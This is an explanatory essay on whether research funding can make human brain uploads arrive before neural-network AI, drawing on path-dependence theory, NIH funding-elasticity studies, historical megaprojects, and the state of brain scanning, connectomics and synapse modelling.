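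### What enthusiasm adds

Money often follows expectations. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study how promises about a technology help to bring it about. If researchers say that something will soon be possible and funders believe them, students enter the field and companies start to make plans. The promise then becomes a target with a deadline. Even people who doubt it may feel obliged to join in, for fear of being left behind if the optimists are right.

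Arthur reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a technology's benefit to a buyer depends on how many people adopt it later, she has to guess which technology will win. A widespread belief that one technology will win can then make it win, even if people had little reason for the belief at first.

Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Chipmakers came to plan around the trend. A company designing a product for release in two years assumed chips would be much denser by then, and its suppliers assumed they had to deliver the machines to make those chips. Companies expected to lose business if they fell behind. From the 1990s, the industry published shared roadmaps that set out what each part of the supply chain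 had to achieve and when.

Dafoe cites Moore's law as a trend so steady that it is hard to explain by individuals' intentions. Van Lente's field treats it as a result of coordination. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the history suggests that expectations had limited power over engineering. In 1975 Moore slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to eventually reach about 10 gigahertz. It had strong reasons to want this and plenty of money to spend, but the chips got too hot, and the fastest version it sold ran at 3.8 gigahertz.

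Moore's law also had an advantage that uploads lack, because sales of each generation of chips helped to pay for the next. Investors could also check every couple of years whether the forecast was holding. A half-finished upload can't do half of a lawyer's job, so enthusiasm for uploads would have to rest on promises for much longer. The partial results that do sell would mostly interest buyers with other goals, such as drug companies and AI developers.

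Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Dotson (2015) examined how social processes lead people to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. If young researchers think that neural-network AI is bound to win and that uploads are hopeless, most will go into AI, which will bring their beliefs closer to the truth. A forecaster who cites the small number of people working on uploads may therefore be measuring opinion as much as difficulty, although that opinion could still be right.

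Ideas also do better when they happen to suit existing equipment. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Google, called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, but never managed to build it with the engineering of his day. Neural networks benefited from chips that companies had designed for video games. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, an unusual kind of neural network that ran poorly on chips built for the calculations ordinary networks need. Researchers are less likely to pursue an idea that is slow to test, even if it is good. She warned that the problem gets worse as companies build more specialised chips, since designing a new one costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years.

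Existing hardware has suited uploads poorly so far. Today's AI chips are very good at arithmetic, but according to the LessWrong estimate, an upload would be limited mostly by memory. One way a donor could clearly help is to fund a chip with a better balance of the two. But the chip would only make an upload cheaper to run, and somebody would still have to scan the brain and work out how its synapses behave.

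### When money can set the order

Lock-in models are about technologies that already work. Arthur assumed that both technologies were openly available and that every buyer knew what each would give her when she bought it. Both steam and petrol cars were on the road in 1896, and engineers had built reactors with several kinds of cooling before electricity companies settled on light water. The models explain which of two such technologies will spread, but not whether anyone will be able to build an upload. Arthur also suggested a version in which adoption only raises the chance of an improvement. That is closer to research, but it still requires a working technology for somebody to adopt first. Until an upload exists, enthusiasts can only pay people to try to make one.

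The models do apply to neural-network AI, which has customers. Its sales help to pay for chips and researchers, and companies are reorganising their work around it, so it gets something like Arthur's bonus from each new adopter. The models would also apply to uploads once uploads existed. Uploads that arrived late might still survive in jobs where clients insist on a particular person, because in Arthur's terms that preference could outweigh even a very large lead. If a client prefers her old adviser's upload by 500 units and each adopter adds 0.1, AI would need a lead of more than 5,000 adopters to win her.

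For technologies that don't exist yet, money can decide which comes first only under fairly strict conditions. Both have to be feasible. They have to need similar amounts of further work, unless the difference in funding is huge. And money has to be able to remove the remaining obstacles. The Navy's reactors met all of these conditions. Several designs worked, none was far ahead when the programme began, and most of the remaining work was engineering that a rich customer could pay for.

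Some obstacles don't respond to money because they involve serial work, steps that must follow one another. If a scientist needs to watch how a synapse changes over a month, hiring a second scientist won't make the month shorter. Suppose that a technology needs S years of serial work and another W years, at today's pace, of work that money can speed up. If extra funding makes the second kind go k times as fast, the technology arrives in S + W/k years. To beat a rival that is due in T years, it needs

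k > W/(T − S),

and if S is as large as T, no speed-up is enough. The table starts with an invented close race, then takes the earlier example of uploads sixty years away and AI ten, and adds serial work to it.

| Years to uploads at today's pace | Serial years among them | Years to rival AI | Speed-up needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 10 | more than 1.4 times |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | more than 6 times |
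| 60 | 5 | 10 | more than 11 times |
| 60 | 8 | 10 | more than 26 times |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | no speed-up is enough |

In the first row, a rich donor might well decide which technology comes first. In the fourth, uploads are as far away as in the second, but eight serial years make the task more than four times as hard. The speed-ups are increases in the pace of work, and achieving them may take a much larger increase in spending.

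The table also assumes that funding uploads does not change when AI arrives. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a push in one direction can provoke a push back, so history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts. AI developers might respond to a serious upload programme by spending more, or they might use its discoveries. If either brought AI forward by one year in the fourth row, from ten years to nine, the speed-up needed for uploads would double, from 26 times to 52.

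## How much sooner does a technology arrive when more is spent on it?

Doubling a research budget rarely doubles the pace of research. Economists describe the relation with a funding elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when research spending rises by one per cent. In the simplest model, the rate of progress is proportional to spending raised to the power λ (the Greek letter lambda), where λ is the elasticity. If spending rises m-fold, the work then goes

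k = m<sup>λ</sup>

times as fast. If λ were 1, ten times the money would bring ten times the pace. If λ were 0, money would make no difference.

Suppose a task would take 40 years at today's budget and λ is 0.5. Multiplying the annual budget by ten makes the work about 3.2 times as fast, so it takes about 13 years. Spending ten times as much per year for 13 years costs a little over three times as much in total as the slower programme.

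If 20 of the 40 years are serial work, the extra money shortens only the other 20 years, to about six, so the task takes about 26 years. Even with an unlimited budget, it would take 20 years.

By the same formula, a donor who wants the work to go k times as fast has to multiply spending by k<sup>1/λ</sup>. The speed-ups below are the ones uploads needed in the hypothetical races against AI that was ten years away.

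| Speed-up needed | Spending if λ = 0.3 | Spending if λ = 0.5 | Spending if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 times | 390 times | 36 times | 13 times |
| 11 times | 3,000 times | 121 times | 31 times |
| 26 times | 52,000 times | 676 times | 105 times |

Whether anyone could afford 36 times today's spending depends on which spending is counted. A field that gets $10 million a year could get $360 million from one very rich donor. But if progress on uploads depends on neuroscience and medical research in general, today's spending is already in the tens of billions of dollars a year, and 36 times that is more than $1 trillion.

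### Why λ is usually below 1

One reason is duplicated effort. In Price's example of blindfolded men picking apples, the first thousand men reach about 632 of the thousand apples, the second thousand add only 233, and the third thousand add 86. Doubling the first thousand men therefore raises the harvest by 37 per cent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45. Real scientists can see what their rivals are doing, so they should waste less effort. Some duplication is also useful, since a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes.

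Skilled people are also scarce and take years to train, so some of a sudden increase in funding goes to higher pay for people already doing the work. Congress doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, and universities built laboratories and hired young scientists in response. When the growth stopped, many more scientists were competing for each grant.

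Finally, sensible funders pay for the best projects first, so extra money goes to less promising ones. Problems may also get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Economists usually put this growing difficulty in a separate term, because it slows a field over time even if the budget stays the same. The simple formula leaves it out, so its estimates for long projects are too optimistic.

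λ can be above 1 over a limited range. Half a particle accelerator discovers nothing, so a donor who pays for the second half may get far more than the first donor did. A neglected field that can't afford one essential machine could be in this position.

### Measuring the effect of research money

λ is hard to measure because funders favour fields that look promising, and those fields might have produced more results even without a bigger budget.

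Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the NIH's funding rules to get around this problem. Committees score grant applications, and each NIH institute then funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. An application just above the cut-off is probably not much better than one just below. If an unusually large share of one research area's borderline applications happens to fall above the cut-off, that area gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise.

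Azoulay and colleagues studied 14,085 combinations of a disease, a scientific approach and a year, from 1980 to 2005. They traced grants to scientific articles, and those articles to patents held by private companies. An extra $10 million for a research area, an increase of about a quarter over the average area's funding, led to about 2.7 more patents, an elasticity of 0.44. When they counted only the patents that cited NIH-funded work directly, the elasticity was 0.72.

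These are among the best available stand-ins for λ. Ten times the money would shorten a 40-year task with no serial work to between 14 and 15 years if λ is 0.44, and to less than eight if it is 0.72. But the 95 per cent range around the 2.7 patents runs from about zero to more than five, so the statistical uncertainty is large. Patents are also a crude measure of progress towards a particular goal. And the windfalls were modest changes to the budgets of established fields, so the results may not apply to a tenfold increase.

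Selection seemed to matter, though not hugely. Without the windfall method, the estimate would have been 0.59 instead of 0.44, and part of that gap could be chance. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the NIH may not be very good at predicting which areas are about to produce useful inventions. If so, its choices wouldn't distort the simple comparison much.

Two other findings in the study are a problem for a donor who wants one technology to arrive before another. First, many of the benefits were slow. Only 20 per cent of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years, although the share was on track to almost double for grants awarded in the early 1990s. Second, more than half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This is good for medicine, but it means the donor may end up helping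 both technologies.

A newer study suggests that the grants near the bottom of the list are still worth making. *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?*, a 2025 article in *Science* by some of the same economists, identified the research that would probably have gone unfunded after such a cut. More than half of the drugs in their sample, all approved since 2000, had patents that cited at least some of that research. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, so this is weaker evidence than the windfall comparison.

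### Getting scientists to change direction

A donor with a new goal also has to find people to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used NIH competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. In these competitions, the NIH sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications. Myers looked at how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money on offer and on how close the subject was to their earlier work.

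Closeness to a topic mattered far more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the closest 1 per cent to a topic had about 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change the content of her work by 30 per cent. The competitions usually offered only $2 million to $3 million in total. Because the $4 million is an expected sum, a scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning would want a grant of $20 million.

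By this estimate, moving a thousand established scientists 30 per cent of the way towards a new subject would cost about $4 billion. The grants also pay for research, so the money isn't all wasted. Myers also found that targeted competitions attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Students are probably cheaper to attract than professors, since they have less to give up, but training them would delay the programme.

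Scientists who won targeted grants published more than similar applicants who lost, and their work was closer to the NIH's chosen topic, but both effects faded after four or five years. A donor who wants to build up a field would therefore have to keep paying, or help create something that keeps people in it after the grants end.

In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied inventions funded during the Second World War by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government agency that organised much of America's wartime research. They found that its money helped create clusters of technology companies around the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because researchers and companies benefited from being near one another and early growth led to more growth.

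The wartime programme was far larger than a single NIH competition, and it supported work that led to products and companies. But we can't infer λ from its lasting effects, because a cluster can grow for thirty years without producing the invention its first sponsor wanted.

### Changing what companies want to invent

Governments can also redirect research without paying for it. Aghion, Dechezlepretre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, examined car patents in 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents for petrol and diesel engines as "dirty" and patents for technologies such as electric and hybrid cars as "clean". When companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they shifted their inventions towards clean cars.

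However, companies also tended to keep inventing what they had invented before. A firm with a long record in combustion engines was more likely to patent another improvement to them, and other inventors' past work influenced it too. The car patents are evidence that researchers can become locked in as Arthur's buyers do, so an uploads programme would be competing for engineers who already have years of experience with neural networks.

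The study is encouraging for people who want to steer technology, because the direction of research did respond to prices. But electric cars could already carry passengers, and everyone could see how a better one would save fuel. It is less clear what a company should do today if promised high prices for uploads in 2050.

### Does buying more of something make it better?

A technology's unit cost tends to fall as total production rises, but this doesn't prove that production causes the fall. Supporters of a technology often argue for buying it early because manufacturers will learn by making it. Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, gives an invented example in which solar panels get 20 per cent cheaper every two years for reasons unrelated to how many are made. Each price cut doubles demand, so total production also doubles every two years. An observer would see costs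 fall by 20 per cent with each doubling and might wrongly conclude that manufacturers were learning from experience.

The Second World War provides a better test, because the US government ordered the weapons it needed whether or not they were getting cheaper. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make ships, aircraft and vehicles, cost data on more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices.

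In the labour records, the hours needed per unit fell by 6.6 per cent a month. Lafond and colleagues attributed about a third of this to a time trend that didn't depend on how much each factory had made. The trend accounted for 60 per cent of the fall in product costs and 54 per cent of the fall in contract prices. Experience explained most of the rest. Each doubling of total output cut labour hours by about 14 per cent but product costs by only about 4 per cent, and the effect varied widely between products.

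Early orders can lower costs, though perhaps only half as much as the raw figures suggest. Lafond and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of learning on the factory floor from that of research and development, which also grew quickly during the war. For uploads, the result is most relevant to equipment that people can already make, such as microscopes and computer chips.

### Five large programmes

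People who think money can decide what gets invented often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Sceptics cite cancer research and efforts to develop fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. Costs in the table are not adjusted for inflation unless it gives another year for the prices.

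| Programme | What people already knew | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | Uranium nuclei can split and release energy, and a bomb looked feasible | About $2 billion | Two types of atomic bomb in about three years |
| Apollo, 1961–72 | Rockets could put a person in orbit | About $26 billion | A Moon landing in eight years |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | How to read short stretches of DNA | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | About 92 per cent of the human genome, two years early |
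| US war on cancer, from 1971 | How to cure a few cancers, but not what makes most cells cancerous | Well over $100 billion | A death rate about a third below its 1991 peak |
| Fusion power, from the 1950s | Fusion releases energy, but not how to keep the fuel hot and confined for long enough | Tens of billions of dollars | Successful experiments, but no working power station |

More than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about 4 per cent. Nobody was sure how best to separate the rare type of uranium that a bomb needs, so the project built plants for three methods at once. It also made plutonium as an alternative. In 1944 physicists found that their simple design for a plutonium bomb wouldn't work, but within about a year they had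 developed and tested a more difficult one. They had a sound theory and could test many of their ideas quickly.

Apollo faced a problem its engineers understood less well. The huge F-1 engines for its rocket tended to develop violent pressure waves, which could destroy them in a fraction of a second. No theory could reliably predict which designs would be stable, so engineers varied the plate that sprayed fuel into the engine, set off small bombs inside to disturb the flame, and kept the designs in which the flame settled down. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. Money did help to find the missing knowledge, because each test was short and engineers could see at once whether the design had failed.

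The Human Genome Project was unusually well suited to extra money. The biochemist Frederick Sanger had published the basic sequencing method in 1977, and companies were selling machines that automated it before the project began. Once the machines were good enough, laboratories could buy hundreds of them and give each a different piece of DNA. The public project's coverage of the genome rose from about a tenth to more than nine-tenths in the roughly 15 months to June 2000. The last 8 per cent was full of repeated sequences that those machines couldn't sort out, and scientists finished it only in 2022, with newer technology.

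Some supporters of the war on cancer hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in the five years after 1971 (more than doubled after inflation), but nobody identified a mutated human gene that drives cancer until the early 1980s. Meanwhile, the institute spent heavily looking for viruses that might cause human cancers. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of these cancers, although the research later helped scientists understand HIV. The leukaemia drug Gleevec reached patients in 2001, and Azoulay and colleagues note that it drew on decades of publicly funded work on gene mutation and cell signalling.

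Cancer research greatly improved some treatments. Doctors raised five-year survival in the most common childhood leukaemia from under 60 per cent in the mid-1970s to about 90 per cent, largely by finding better doses and combinations of drugs they already had. But much of the fall in the overall cancer death rate came from people giving up smoking, rather than from the kind of cure the programme's early supporters had in mind.

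Governments never paid for the fastest version of fusion development, so fusion is a less clear case than its critics suggest. In 1976, American planners estimated how soon they could build a demonstration power plant at various budgets. They expected to have one by about 1990 with the highest budget, and thought they might never build one with the lowest. Federal funding eventually fell below even the lowest budget. This supports the complaint that fusion was short of money, but the dates were the planners' own untested forecasts.

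There were also obstacles that a larger budget might not have removed quickly. Fusion fuel leaked heat in ways that theory hadn't predicted, and researchers often needed a bigger machine to find out what would happen next. One such machine is ITER, an international fusion experiment in France. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, and under the schedule announced in 2024 it won't run on its full fuel mixture until 2039.

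### The programmes people forget

Five famous programmes are not a fair sample, because expensive failures are less well remembered. Between 1946 and 1961, the American government spent about $1 billion, half the nominal cost of the Manhattan Project, trying to build a nuclear-powered aeroplane, but no aeroplane ever flew on nuclear power. One problem was the heavy shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, two months before he asked Congress for a Moon landing. More recently, Europe's Human Brain Project had a large budget but did not produce the brain simulation its founder had promised.

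Funders also choose when to spend. Roosevelt approved a full-scale bomb programme only after British scientists had calculated that a bomb was feasible. An effort with the same budget in 1930 would have started before fission was discovered. Kennedy asked his advisers for a space goal that America had a good chance of reaching before the Soviet Union. If governments wait until a project looks achievable, their successes will make funding seem to speed up technology more than it does.

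The bias can also work the other way. Governments keep paying for cancer research because cancer kills so many people, however hard it is to cure. The contrast between cancer research and Apollo reflects the difference between the problems at least as much as the effect of money. The NIH windfalls are therefore better evidence, although they are much smaller than the programme that upload enthusiasts would need.

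### What money can hurry

Money is most useful when people know what to build and the work divides into many similar pieces. If one microscope would take a thousand years to scan something, a thousand microscopes could do it in one year, so λ for that part of the work is close to 1. Money can also pay for several methods when nobody knows which will work. If four independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of success, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if all four depend on the same missing idea, they may all fail.

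Wartime funding for penicillin succeeded with one production method and failed with another. American companies with government support learned to grow penicillin-producing mould in enormous tanks, and production rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Meanwhile, the British and American governments backed an effort to synthesise penicillin chemically, without the mould. It eventually involved about a thousand chemists but produced no practical method. John Sheehan of MIT worked out a general synthesis in 1957, after developing gentler reactions that didn't break the molecule apart.

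Long experiments are the other difficulty, but they delay progress less when a team can run many at once. Suppose neuroscientists have a list of 64 possible rules for how a synapse changes during learning, and each rule takes six months to test. If they can afford to test eight at a time, they may need four years to get through the list. With eight times the money, they could test all 64 at once and finish in six months. But if the right rule isn't on the list, the extra money will help them rule out all 64 sooner, and someone will still have to think of the right one.

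## What still has to be achieved before a human brain can be uploaded?

Researchers know roughly how to scan a human brain and could divide the work among thousands of machines, so the project would resemble a much larger Human Genome Project. Finding out how synapses learn is more like cancer research in 1971, because nobody knows how much is left to discover.

Few people are working on either problem with uploads in mind. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They doubt that the total exceeds 5,000 even when people in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included.

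The LessWrong writer who estimated the cost of running an upload thinks that emulation research gets only tens of millions of dollars a year, at the low end. Basic neuroscience, which supplies most of the methods, gets far more. Schons estimates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that it received about $8 billion worldwide over the past ten years, or $800 million a year, excluding medical research on the brain. Other estimates range from $500 million to $4 billion a year, depending on what counts as basic. A donor with $1 billion could therefore fund decades of emulation research at its present size. Whether that would produce decades' worth of progress depends on what is limiting the research.

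### Scanning the brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than 100 trillion synapses. The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so a scan has to resolve details of 10 to 20 nanometres throughout a volume of about 1.2 litres. No scanner can do this in a living person. Functional MRI averages over about a cubic millimetre, which contains tens of thousands of neurons, and light microscopes can pick out single cells only near the surface of the brain. Technicians would have to preserve the brain with chemicals and cut it up, which the person would not survive.

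The established method is electron microscopy. Technicians stain the preserved tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph each slice with a beam of electrons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that 20 electron microscopes running day and night would need about five years, or 100 microscope-years, to image a mouse brain, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same speed it would take 240,000 microscope-years, or ten years with 24,000 microscopes. The LessWrong writer puts the cost at around $100 billion, but multiplying the Wellcome Trust's figure by 2,400 gives at least $480 billion.

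Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. Ordinary light microscopes blur together details less than about 200 nanometres apart. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies and add water. As the gel swells, it pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. If it swells twentyfold in every direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 400 nanometres apart, so a light microscope can distinguish them.

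Expanding a brain 24-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by nearly 14,000. Schons calculates that a human brain would then fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh 19 tonnes. Before expanding it, technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. The LessWrong writer estimates that each block would need four or five days of chemical treatment but only about an hour and a half of a technician's time, so 900 people could process them all in a year.

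Imaging would take longer. Researchers have used LICONN, one of the most advanced expansion methods, to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. This is slower than electron microscopy, but the LICONN team used fairly ordinary optics. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, although not yet at the resolution needed to trace every neuron. The last row of the table assumes that engineers will combine that speed with LICONN's resolution.

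| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse | Microscope-years for a human | Rough cost for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 100 | 240,000 | $100 billion or more |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 370 | 900,000 | About $54 billion for microscopes alone |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 7 | 16,000 | About $4 billion |

The $54 billion figure is based on microscopes that cost $300,000 each and last five years. The $4 billion is for a scan that takes one year and uses 16,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year, but the machines are fairly simple, and someone would presumably build a factory to fill a large order.

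Expansion microscopy can also reveal some of the brain's chemistry. Different receptor proteins affect how a synapse behaves, but they look much the same in an electron microscope. In expanded tissue, technicians can label about five proteins at a time with fluorescent antibodies, then repeat the staining for others. Nobody knows how many proteins researchers would need to label for an upload. If they needed 100, they would have to image the brain 20 times, which would take 320,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000. Not knowing which proteins matter can therefore be very expensive, especially if researchers discover the gap after they have cut up the brain.

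### Turning pictures into a wiring diagram

Software then has to turn the images into a connectome, or wiring diagram, by lining up the slices and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the raw images of a human brain would fill at least a billion terabytes, a few per cent of the world's digital storage. Compression would reduce this a good deal, and the finished wiring diagram would be hundreds of thousands of times smaller.

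The software makes two kinds of mistake: splitting one neuron into several, or merging several into one. Even rare mistakes add up over long distances. Suppose a program makes a mistake once in every 100,000 slices. A nerve fibre that crosses half a millimetre of a fly's brain passes through about 17,000 slices, and the program has an 85 per cent chance of following it correctly. A fibre that runs for a centimetre through a human brain passes through about 330,000 slices, and the chance falls below 4 per cent.

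People therefore have to check the results. Checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. The Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a whole mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, far more than the imaging, and that the project could last 17 years.

Schons is much more optimistic in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks a mouse connectome is now possible in about five years for $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, Google's new tracing program PATHFINDER, and protein "barcodes" that make neurons easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER increases the tissue a person can check in an hour 84-fold, from about 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometres.

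The $100 million is at the low end of Schons's estimates. In the guide, he expected the first mouse connectome to cost $200 million to $300 million and later ones $50 million to $75 million each, because the equipment would already be in place. The Wellcome Trust's figure for the cost of checking, divided by 84, is still $83 million to $250 million. To finish the whole project for $100 million, researchers will probably need even better software or working barcodes.

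E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing the barcodes. Its researchers genetically alter an animal's neurons so that each makes a random selection from 20 proteins, which gives about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) possible barcodes. Several neurons in a mouse's brain would share each barcode, but two neighbours rarely would, so a computer could match up the pieces of a neuron even where it had failed to trace the connection between them. This would be harder to use for uploads, because somebody would have to alter a living person's neurons.

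Without barcodes, checking a human brain at PATHFINDER's speed would cost about $200 billion to $600 billion. For the whole connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. It has fallen 165-fold, from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. But mouse neurons still cost about $1,000 each to check, so reaching one cent would take a 100,000-fold drop. Schons says many experts expect software to take over nearly all the checking within a few years. If they are right, the cost of tracing will depend mostly on computing.

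### How neurons respond to one another

Researchers understand fast signalling, which takes thousandths of a second, better than anything else in the functional model. A neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires if the total is high enough. In a common simplified model, its voltage V changes according to

τ dV/dt = −(V − V<sub>0</sub>) + R·I,

where I is the incoming current, R is the neuron's resistance, V<sub>0</sub> is its resting voltage and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse to its neighbours and resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and describe the channels through which charged atoms cross its membrane.

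Physiologists have tested equations of this kind since the 1950s. Thought also seems to tolerate disruption fairly well, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. So an upload's fast signalling might not have to be perfect.

However, the equations don't include the right numbers for each neuron. A detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable values, and many different combinations may fit the same recordings. The obvious solution is to record every neuron in a living brain and adjust the model until it matches, but nobody has recorded even 90 per cent of an animal's neurons individually at the same time. Measuring each neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, while the best current recordings, made in mice, produce about 20 million. Schons expects recordings of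 a whole mouse brain to be decades away and thinks recording a whole human brain may never be possible.

His alternative is to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Researchers would record activity in small pieces of many brains, scan the same pieces, and train a program to predict the activity from the scans. The program could then fill in the missing values for a brain that nobody had recorded. Holler and colleagues provided some evidence for this in 2021, when they found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength.

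Evidence from the worm *C. elegans* is less encouraging. In 2023, Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't wired to. A scan might still reveal where those chemicals act, but only if researchers know which molecules to label. Schons calls prediction from structure the most promising route to larger brains, but says it might fail entirely.

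### How synapses learn

The update rules are a harder problem. Within seconds, a busy synapse can become temporarily stronger or weaker. Lasting changes in strength develop over minutes or hours, and over days or weeks neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. If w is the strength of a synapse, an update rule is a function h such that

w(later) = w(now) + h(activity, chemistry, w(now)).

A perfect scan would reveal the strength of each synapse (w) at one moment, but not how that strength changes with activity (h). Suppose the scan shows a synapse with a strength of 10. A week earlier the strength might have been 5 and rising, or 15 and falling, and the scan would look the same. Researchers can't scan the brain again a week later, because the first scan destroys it. They could scan half of a group of mice before training and the other half after, then compare the averages. This might show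 which kinds of synapse tend to grow, but not how any one synapse responded to its own activity.

Every way of watching a synapse over time misses something important. Light microscopes can follow the larger parts of some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for weeks, but they don't reveal most of the synapses' chemistry. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure, but they don't receive the signals they would in a brain. Experiments have still produced useful rules. For example, many synapses grow stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. It is unclear how well such rules predict what happens in ordinary life, when sleep, stress and hormones also affect learning.

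A copy without update rules would keep every synapse at the strength it had in the scan. It might recognise its sister and answer a question, if the fast signalling were good enough, but it couldn't form a lasting memory of the conversation. After a surgeon removed part of his brain in 1953 to treat epilepsy, Henry Molaison usually forgot new events within minutes. The copy would be worse off, because it also couldn't learn physical skills with practice, as Molaison could.

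Slightly wrong rules might be harder to notice. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, can impair the formation of new memories while leaving a person able to talk sensibly. An upload with a comparable fault might do well in an hour-long interview but become less like the original over the following months.

The LessWrong writer suggests growing huge numbers of human neurons from stem cells, stimulating them in different ways and examining their molecules at set times. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same update rules as neurons in a brain. Each batch also needs one to three months to mature. But researchers might have to do most of this work only once, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring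 than in their update rules.

### From worms to people

Researchers have simulated parts of several animals' brains, but no animal's complete behaviour.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded individually at once | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half | 136 neurons steer a virtual worm towards a chemical |
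| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | 70–80 per cent, about once a second | A visual circuit keeps a robot fish in place in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in a female brain and a male nervous system | About 1 per cent | Nearly the whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, partly checked | 1–2 per cent | About 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
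| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | About a thousand neurons | All 86 billion in simplified form, with mostly guessed wiring |

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still can't produce a convincing digital worm, as sceptics often point out. This is strong evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the field has been small and the worm is surprisingly difficult to study. Its neurons are hard to follow under a microscope because it twists as it crawls, and much of its signalling happens outside its synapses. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

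Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, and his colleagues built the best-known fly model in 2024. It has more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on the connectome of a female fly. They used the simplified voltage equation for every neuron and adjusted only one number, which set the strength of all the synapses together. They chose its value so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons activated a neuron that extends its mouthpart. The model then made 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and cleaning the antennae, and 91 per cent were correct.

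That is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't mean the model reproduces 91 per cent of a fly. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. It omits direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the chemistry that changes a fly's mood or alertness, and it can't learn.

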